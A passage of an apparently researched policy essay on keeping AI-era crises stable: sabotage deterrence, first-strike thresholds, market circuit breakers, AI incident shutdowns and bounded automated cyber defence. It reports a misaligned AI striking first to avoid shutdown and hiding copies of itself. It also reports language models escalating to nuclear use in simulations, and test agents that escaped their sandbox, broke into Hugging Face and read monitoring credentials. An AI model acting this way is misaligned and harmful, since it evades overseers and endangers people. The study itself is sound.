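*Syft 0.5* (2021) shows that the privacy software can be built, but analysing a hospital's records is very different from checking a hostile state's data centre. Software alone isn't enough, since an owner who wants to cheat can refuse to install an update. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

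### Watching a rival and threatening sabotage

A state that can't inspect a rival's project can still spy on it. Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on such spying. They argue that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Each state would sabotage a rival's project before it was finished, and because they would all know this, none would start one.

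The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and then bomb data centres. It could then threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival would have a chance to stop after each step. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to discuss which projects would provoke one. Their main example of such a project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

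The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could retaliate after being hit. Under MAIM, however, a state would attack before being hit.

If the threat works, the rival slows down or avoids the most dangerous methods, and L increases for both sides. But the watcher also has to consider when sabotage would stop working. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack. Suppose a government expects a rival to finish in 12 months and needs 3 months to detect the project, assess it and prepare a strike. Its decision window is 9 months if sabotage would work until the rival finishes, but only 3 if the rival will be able to block any sabotage after month 6.

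The rival can move this deadline by improving its defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain. The watcher would have to choose between attacking early and making a much more dangerous attack later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a project's security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from getting its models but weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. Nobody knows whether a project can stay in that range for years.

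### The critics and the reply

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that states can't reliably tell when a rival's AI project has advanced far enough to warrant an attack. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can keep going in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Recursive self-improvement might also happen too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to secure them by threatening sabotage. MIRI replies that the threat isn't credible until a state can already detect the work it threatens to sabotage.

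MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart a damaged run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about AI races, players representing the US and China often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly.

Attacks that only slow a rival have a serious weakness if the aim is to deter it. A slower race has some value for people who want more time, but that time would come from nuclear powers continuously attacking each other.

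Arnold concentrates on the mistakes a government might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new algorithm and fail to act when it should. As with missile alarms, if real breakouts are rare, most alarms will be false. Secrecy and planted information would make mistakes more likely. Governments that spy to look for danger can also steal the secrets they need to catch up. Each side may come to think it has to strike first because it believes the other is thinking the same.

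Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the likely result of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable.

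Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. States would spy, misjudge and consider preventive war even if nobody had written a strategy, and they think clear steps and regular talks make these dangers less likely. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. The US has never said precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

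They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state that raced regardless. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to talk or admit inspectors would reveal its intentions. Fear of sabotage could eventually push both sides to accept inspections that neither would agree to voluntarily.

This answers the complaint about vague triggers well, but it deals less well with timing. If spies need two months to notice and confirm a recursion, they will have plenty of time if it lasts a year but none if it lasts three weeks. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides have only projections. The race creates the motive to attack, but plans for sabotage give officials an attack they can carry out and a date after which it will fail. MAIM is most likely to lengthen the decision window early in a project, when a watcher can wait for better information.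 It probably shortens the window late in a project, when defences are improving and the evidence is unclear.

Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, with China watching the US. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay US development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US would back down in response. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and he thinks that whether any resulting stand-off lasted would depend on verification.

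MIRI instead proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States can see both from outside, long before anyone trains a dangerous model, so they would have time to check a suspicion before acting on it. However, drawing the line there would also block many harmless uses of AI.

Mazarr would drop the threats and have the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single decisive moment. He also wants better intelligence on rival projects, and wants the US to hide, disperse or protect its data centres. These measures conflict if both sides adopt them. Hiding a data centre makes a first strike harder, but it also removes the rival's earliest sign of what is being built, and a promise not to attack is easier to believe from a country whose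 projects others can see.

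## Slowing escalation with pauses, circuit breakers and less fear of a first strike

Crises move quickly partly because each side fears that the other will attack first. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with a burglary. An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, works out how likely an attack has to be before striking first makes sense.

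### When it is better to wait

Let P be the value of peace, F the value of striking first, S the value of being struck first, and q the chance that the rival strikes. A government that waits gets (1 − q)P + qS on average, and one that strikes gets F. Waiting is therefore better when

q < (P − F) / (P − S)

This simplifies Schelling's condition by giving a first strike the same value whether or not the rival was about to attack.

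Suppose peace is worth 0, striking first −40 and being struck first −100. Striking first is then the better choice if the chance of an attack is above 40%, so an alarm with an even chance of being real would justify a strike. If hardening halves the loss from being struck first, that outcome is worth −50 and the threshold rises to 80%. Leaders who receive the same alarm would then do better to wait, which gives them time to check it.

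Some hardening also protects a country from retaliation. Offline backups, for example, help it recover both from a surprise cyberattack and from retaliation for a cyberattack it launched. If hardening lifts F to −20 as well, the threshold falls back to 0.40.

Schelling's answer is to protect retaliatory weapons more than the people they defend. A force that can survive an attack gives its owner less reason to hurry. It also makes a first strike less useful to the rival, which raises the rival's threshold for attacking.

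| Invented case | P | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 0 | −40 | −100 | 0.40 |
| Hardening reduces the harm of being struck | 0 | −40 | −50 | 0.80 |
| Hardening also blunts retaliation | 0 | −20 | −50 | 0.40 |
| The rival protects its retaliatory weapons | 0 | −70 | −100 | 0.70 |

By this reasoning, Schelling concluded that larger arsenals on both sides could make a first strike less tempting. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one on the ground. To prevent retaliation, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Schelling also hoped that nobody would find a reliable way to detect missile submarines, though he accepted that the US Navy had to look for one. AI that made submarines easy to find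 would lower S for their owners and, with it, the threshold.

Waiting is riskier in a long stand-off than in a short one because the chance of being attacked accumulates. A 5% chance each month comes to about 46% over a year. A government that expected the danger to last all year would do better to strike at once if its threshold for striking first were 0.40, but could wait if it were 0.80.

### How fear can feed on itself

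Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could make each other increasingly afraid until one attacks. He found that this doesn't happen if both calculate carefully and know how likely the other is to attack irrationally or by accident. If both probabilities are below a threshold, neither player chooses to attack. If one is above it, both attack immediately.

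Governments that act on imperfect warnings can fall into a spiral. A government that feels threatened may accept weaker evidence before it retaliates, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival notices and lowers its own standard of evidence. Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking by mistake and adds a fixed fraction of the other side's chance. If the fraction is a half, both settle at 4%. If it is nine-tenths, both settle at 20%, and if it is 1 or more, the chance keeps rising. AI that adjusts alert levels within seconds would not necessarily increase the fraction, but the spiral could run to its end before anyone noticed.

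Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive, but neither can see how long the other will wait to be sure. Schelling therefore looks for changes that a rival can observe, such as giving up weapons useful only for a surprise attack. A rich country might also pay for its rival's warning system. He compares them to distrustful business partners who each need a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

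### The 2010 flash crash

Financial markets also have spirals in which each side reacts to the other's fear, and exchanges can stop them by halting trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program was selling E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of US shares. It sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Long-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts in all and bought only about 50,000. The price fell about 5% in four and a half minutes.

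At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them, according to IFM (2011), a US finance institute. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising, so the pause had worked without anyone stopping or identifying the program.

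Five seconds is far too short for people to deliberate. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade body, the safeguard is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, new buyers can bid for what these orders are selling.

The price reached its low for the day exactly when the pause began, which suggests that the pause helped. But the price may have been about to turn anyway, and one crash is too little evidence to tell. The recovery was also incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting than before. Many shares kept falling after the E-mini had recovered, and a few briefly traded for a cent.

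Halting one market had left the others running under their own rules. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that regulators thought these differences might have made the crash worse. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, made soon after the crash, Chilton, a member of the US futures regulator, called for "deep breath mechanisms" and a more standardised brief halt.

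US exchanges and regulators introduced several such rules over the next three years:

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| CME's stop logic (already in use in 2010) | Stop-loss orders about to push the price too far | 5 seconds |
| Single-share pauses (from June 2010) | A 10% move within five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Limit up–limit down (from 2013, replacing single-share pauses) | A share stuck at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
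| Market-wide halt (revised in 2013) | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure (revised in 2013) | The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Rest of the day |

An official advisory committee concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A few seconds can interrupt a loop between programs, but people who have just learned of a pandemic need longer to work out what it means. Market-wide halts stopped US trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020.

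China's experience shows how a badly designed halt can speed up a panic. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause in share trading after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after 7%. Shares hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators then suspended the rule. A likely explanation is that investors who saw a closure coming hurried to sell before it locked them in. This resembles fear of a first strike, because the approaching halt put anyone who waited at a disadvantage.

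### Making speed worth less

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Most exchanges trade continuously and handle orders one at a time, so the first trader to react to news gets the profit. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for data between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Once every serious competitor has bought that speed, none has an advantage.

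Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at one price. In a 100-millisecond auction, a trader who is 1 millisecond faster has an advantage only when news arrives in the final millisecond, about 1% of the time. Traders who react to the same news have to compete by offering a better price.

Rival governments could borrow the idea by agreeing to respond to each other's moves only at fixed times. A faster AI would then give a government little advantage, and people could use the time in between to deliberate.

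Governments would find it much harder than exchanges to enforce such a rule. An exchange carries out every trade in its market, so it can stop everyone at once, and a regulator can make all the exchanges stop together. Traders can accept a halt because their competitors have to stop too. Prices are public, so there is little dispute about whether the market has reached the limit, and exchanges can cancel some bad trades afterwards. Two rival states have no authority above them, may disagree about who did what, and can't undo a missile strike. A company does have comparable power over the AI agents on its own servers, and so does a cloud provider over its customers' agents.

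### Circuit breakers for AI incidents

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that automatic halts suit some failures of AI control but not others. They suit accidental failures, in which no AI is trying to defeat the people in charge. For example, AI agents might react to one another too fast for anyone to supervise, or compete for electricity until supplies run short. A circuit breaker can stop this by cutting the connections between the agents, much as it stops a market crash. Power grids and nuclear reactors already have automatic shutdowns of this kind.

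An adversarial AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to what people do. Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures against it, with officials of higher rank authorising each step. Each measure stays in place until checks show that the threat has gone.

| Severity | Circuit breakers for an accident | Graduated measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0, up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures |
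| Class 1, serious limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks, controls on computing | Cutting networks, denying access to computing, a coordinated international response |
| Class 2, widespread shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Switching off power and production despite catastrophic harm |

False alarms limit how far anyone can automate the severe measures. A circuit breaker that checks for trouble every minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, will go off by mistake about once every two years. That is tolerable if it pauses one data centre for an hour, but not if it cuts off a country's electricity. For this reason, Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally a poor fit for Class 2.

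An adversary who learns the rule might also keep its activity just below the limit or trigger a shutdown on purpose. Ending the shutdown is also risky, because the system may have hidden copies of itself on people's phones and computers that could restart when the network returns. After an accident, by contrast, engineers may only have to disable whatever let the agents coordinate.

People may not know at first which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two can overlap and leaves detection and verification outside the framework. A pause that does little harm and can be reversed makes sense in either case. Deciding when to restart is harder. It seems safer to assume an adversary is involved until investigators have ruled one out.

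A misaligned AI may also have reason to strike first. Gruetzemacher warns that a system that expects people to replace it soon may take large risks. If shutdown is the worst outcome for such a system, it has little to lose by acting first. An immediate pause gives it less time to do so than a slow series of announced measures. Gruetzemacher also expects resilient infrastructure to deter such a system by making a takeover less likely to succeed.

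### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Graduated measures are most useful if the other side sometimes backs down, but language models hardly ever did in simulations by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads but much larger conventional forces.

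Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, making 21 in total. Nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. A side could also win early by building a large enough lead.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne scored each option for his analysis, giving a tactical nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

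Nuclear moves also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the added severity was unintended.

| Model | Open-ended games, won–lost | Deadline games, won–lost | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 7% |
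| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 14% |

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won 75% of its games with deadlines. These win and loss figures exclude the three games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2's peak escalation score was typically 175 in open-ended games, which means moving nuclear weapons forward without using them. In games with deadlines it was typically 900, which falls between the scores for threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

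In one deadline game, two states competed for mineral rights, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", so it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, it showed restraint for most of the first 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on turn 19 after Gemini had dismissed its warnings as a bluff.

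All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, and the accident rule raised them to all-out war. An accident is more likely to end in catastrophe when the intended action is close to the top of the scale.

Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves, which included threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

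### How much the simulations can show

Twelve games is a small sample, but GPT-5.2's reversal is unlikely to be pure luck. If its six wins had been spread at random across the twelve games, it would have lost all four open-ended ones only about 3% of the time. A larger problem is that, as Payne acknowledges, the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. In the first-strike scenario, both leaders were told that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In the regime-survival scenario, they were told that leaders had to consider all options despite the taboo on nuclear weapons. The open-ended games concerned alliances and rising powers, where less was at stake.

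GPT-5.2 also escalated sharply in the two deadline scenarios that did not use such extreme language, and it won all four games it played in them. That makes it more plausible that the deadlines mattered. To find out, someone would have to run the same scenario many times and change only the deadline.

The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, so a side that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded too. The rules may therefore explain much of the absence of concessions, which Payne finds alarming. The figures for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike and so counts as passing that level.

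The models are also old by December 2026, and they differed greatly from one another. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond talk of nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, the game ended in seven turns. These results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, argues that Payne's King's College simulations offer limited insight into real crises. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, including one between the US and China over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, and that use usually stayed limited. Stalemates and pauses were common. Keay's results are less severe than Payne's, but in both sets the dangerous moment comes when a side expects to lose and thinks it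 has little time left to prevent it.

Answering moves at fixed times removes the reward for speed and gives people time to think, but it doesn't remove the reward for going further than the opponent. In Payne's games, both sides moved at the same time, so neither could gain by being faster, and they still escalated.

The results suggest that making deadlines less final could also help. If the mineral rights had gone to both states in proportion to their territory, GPT-5.2 would have had less reason to gamble on the last turn. A pause between real rivals could cause the same problem if each side expected the positions held when it began to become permanent. Both would then rush to improve their positions beforehand, like the Chinese investors who sold before the market closed.

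### Instructions that make models escalate less

Governments that use language models as advisers can also change how the models are set up. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested simple ways to do this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 possible actions. Elbaum and Panter ran each setup ten times and scored how far the countries escalated.

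They first lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. They then restored the original temperature and added a short piece of text to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | Under 1 point lower | 8% |
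| An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about de-escalation helped much more than giving it general knowledge about the subject. It also reduced nuclear actions from about six across the ten runs to none. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version, but by less.

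Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment gives only narrow support for that conclusion, because it tested one small model in a crisis that started from neutral conditions and had no deadline. GPT-5.2 was also restrained in Payne's open-ended games, but not when a deadline made restraint look like certain defeat. An instruction to de-escalate might fail under the same pressure. Lowering the sampling temperature helps only if the model's most likely answer is mild.

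Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A government might remove the instruction if it thought a more aggressive adviser would win, and GPT-5.2's losses in the open-ended games would seem to support that belief. A government might keep an instruction longer if it made the adviser describe a peaceful option before recommending force, because leaders could still reject that option.

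### Hotlines and US–China arrangements

Better instructions for one side's AI don't help the other side interpret an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of Payne's games, and the side responsible could have explained them in a public statement. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. Claude wrote that its accident could "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

Rival governments have set up hotlines partly to deal with such misunderstandings. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, important messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following year. It carried text instead of speech, which gave leaders time to check the translation and think before replying. During the Middle East war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Washington used the link to tell Moscow that the US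 aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it.

A message like that lowers the rival's estimate of q, the chance of an attack, and shortens the time the rival needs to analyse what it sees. But the message has to arrive early enough and reach the right people. If writing, translating and answering it takes 15 minutes, the exchange won't fit into the 10-minute decision window of the hypothetical missile attack. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the notice did not get to the radar crews, and the launch set off an alert that reached President Boris Yeltsin.

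The US and China agreed to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but China has sometimes refused to use it. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had suspended several military talks in August 2022 and agreed to resume them in November 2023. In November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the two countries had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems.

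The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a useful statement of intent, but it has no means of checking compliance. It also leaves each side free to rely on AI for warning and analysis, which can amount to delegating the decision.

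A hotline for AI incidents would need to include the companies that run the systems, because they would probably notice an uncontrolled agent first. It would also have to deal with distrust between governments. Suppose an AI agent on American servers attacks a Chinese power company. Washington could say that nobody ordered the attack, but it would say the same if it had ordered it. Shutting down the agent and giving Chinese investigators its activity logs would be more convincing, because a government that had ordered the attack would be ending its own operation and exposing its role.

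## Automated defence within limits that people set in advance

Some attacks leave no time to consult anyone, so a machine has to act first to lengthen the decision window. If an intruder can move from one computer to the next within minutes, software can disconnect the first computer immediately and let people decide what to do next. Finding and patching flaws beforehand makes break-ins rarer but doesn't stop one that is under way. Disconnecting one's own computer doesn't require anyone else's agreement, unlike setting up a circuit breaker between rivals.

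### How fast intruders move

In 2025, criminals who broke into a network took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to a second, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the annual threat report from the security company CrowdStrike (2026). CrowdStrike calls this interval "breakout time" and says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. In one intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes, as Salivio (2026) reported in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*.

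These figures are based on data from 2025, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC dated to September 2026, so the current average may well be shorter. Other writers have repeated the figures as if they were current. *BlueSTAR*, a paper on automated defence (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), said in September that the average "is now 29 minutes".

Suppose isolating one computer is enough only until the intruder reaches a second. L is then 29 minutes in an average case. If detection takes 5 minutes, analysis 10 and disconnection 2, people have 12 minutes to decide, which might be enough for someone already at a screen. In the 27-second case, the intruder reaches the second computer before anyone sees an alert.

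Automated defences can also be too slow. The system that Boboila and colleagues built checks for signs of attack about once a minute. Even if it responded instantly, a check would fall inside a given 27-second interval only 45% of the time. Barriers already in place, such as a divided network, are the only reliable protection against the fastest intruders.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

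The attack on Hugging Face shows how fast an AI intruder works in practice. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their usual refusals (OpenAI, 2026). The models were supposed to solve the test problems inside a closed environment. They found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke into its systems to get them.

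Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the timeline. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. A person reading one action a minute would need 293 hours, nearly three times as long as the intrusion lasted.

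The 22-second average measures activity rather than progress, because the agents worked in many places at once and most attempts failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face's staff had to find the successful path among thousands of failed ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the intruder was new in its speed and autonomy rather than its techniques.

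AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sorted the company's security alerts, and that connecting several of them exposed the intrusion. Other AI agents then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model in advance, because looking for one during an attack lengthens the analysis.

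The agents had spread through several parts of the network over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had much more time. On 27 June, 12 days before the first recorded action against Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by its agents. Sabin reports that on-call staff looked into it and decided the test could continue. A pause would have delayed some research and harmed nobody. Speed was not the problem at this stage, but a rule that paused the test automatically could still have helped, because staff would have needed a reason to restart the test rather than a reason to stop it. The case for pausing is easier to see in hindsight, though, and people who get many harmless alerts may restart without much thought.

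### How an action envelope works

Ghanem proposes an "action envelope" for security decisions that can't wait for a person. An accountable person first lists the actions the machine may take, then limits each one by target, number and duration. Every action also needs a time limit for undoing it, and engineers have to show in tests that they can meet that limit.

During an attack, the machine may act within these limits without approval, but only people may change them. It records each action and alerts a supervisor, who can stop or reverse it. Any action outside the limits must wait for approval, even if the chance to act is lost.

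Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much freedom a machine should have: how much harm a mistake would do, how easily people could undo it, whether people have time to review an action before the machine takes it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the machine's inputs. The time criterion compares the decision window W with the deliberation time H. If W is shorter than H, people don't have time to approve each action, so they must choose between automation within limits set in advance (an envelope) and no automation.

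Under these rules, software could sort alerts without supervision because sorting changes nothing on the network. It could temporarily block a suspicious address within limits that people had set in advance. It could also isolate a working computer within such limits, but only if engineers had tested a way to restore it automatically. Otherwise, a person would have to approve each isolation.

Restricting automated defence to a list of reversible actions is not enough if it can apply them to the wrong target. Boboila and colleagues gave a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, raw security logs during a simulated attack and recorded the actions it proposed without carrying them out. Of 469 proposed actions, 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine. A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did no better on a sample of 20 calls, proposing to isolate a critical engineering workstation 11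 times and the defender's own security server 9 times.

GPT-4o-mini did far better when other software first condensed the logs into short reports on who had done what. It proposed four actions in seven minutes, all against the right targets, and contained the attack. The poor results therefore came largely from giving it uncondensed logs, but a list of forbidden targets would have limited the damage in either case.

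The automated defence must also be unable to rewrite its own limits. According to Sabin, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud on 19 July and could read credentials belonging to its monitoring tool. Limits offer little protection if a capable intruder can edit them, so the software that enforces them should run on a separate system.

### Disconnecting part of a hospital network

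In an invented example, a hospital's chief executive signs an envelope after consulting doctors and network engineers.

| Part of the hospital | What the machine may do alone | Longest time to undo it | If nobody decides before the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing office | Disconnect the whole office for 4 hours | 2 minutes | It stays disconnected |
| Medical imaging | Cut the link to the image archive for 30 minutes while scanners keep working | 5 minutes | The link comes back |
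| Patient records | Stop up to ten suspect accounts from making changes for 30 minutes | 1 minute | The accounts work again |
| Intensive-care monitors and drug pumps | Alert staff only | – | – |
| Any system | Propose wiping a computer or deleting an account, but not do it | – | Nothing happens |

An intruder gets into a billing computer at 02:10 and, if nobody intervenes, will reach the patient records at 03:10, so L is 60 minutes. Detection takes 5 minutes, analysis 10 and execution 5, which leaves a decision window, W, of 40 minutes. The manager and senior doctor on call need 60 minutes to wake up, talk to the wards and decide.

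At 02:25 the machine disconnects the billing office, 14 minutes before an average intruder would have moved to a second computer. The manager and doctor now have until 06:25 to decide whether to disconnect more of the hospital, send ambulances elsewhere or rebuild the billing computers. With the same 20 minutes of delays, W is 235 minutes. If the alarm was false, the office can be back online within 2 minutes of their decision.

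The last column of the table matters because an intruder may wait for a restriction to end. Boboila and colleagues point out that lifting a restriction too early lets an attacker return with the same stolen password, while keeping it too long disrupts legitimate work. The billing office can stay offline until morning, but doctors may need old scans to treat a patient, so the hospital restores the link to the scans and accepts more risk from the intruder.

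The hold gives staff more time only if the intruder is still confined to billing. If the intruder has already reached another department, staff may relax while the attack continues there. Intensive care gets no automatic protection because a wrong disconnection could kill someone. The hospital therefore has to separate intensive care devices from the rest of the network beforehand. Ghanem also warns that physical systems would need their own rules on consequences. Engineers can't undo what happens to a patient while a network link is down, even though they can restore the link in minutes.

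### What trials of automated defence have found

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of AI attackers and defenders. The researchers ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each, in which two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent attacking and another defending, all running Claude Sonnet 4, which gave 46 attempts at each role.

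| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

The gap between 54.3% and 28.3% is statistically significant (p = 0.0193). Under the two stricter standards, Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defence, but 46 attempts are too few to rule out a large one. On the strictest standard, attackers succeeded nearly twice as often as defenders.

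The conditions were also uneven. Defending agents started with full administrator access to their computers, while attackers received only an address. But an attacker needed just one way in, and the strictest standard required a defender to leave no way in that the attacker could use.

Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, only 11 kept their service fully available. Some of the others failed because of an unrelated change. In a hospital, such a disruption could do as much harm as the intruder. This is the most useful result for setting limits on automated defence.

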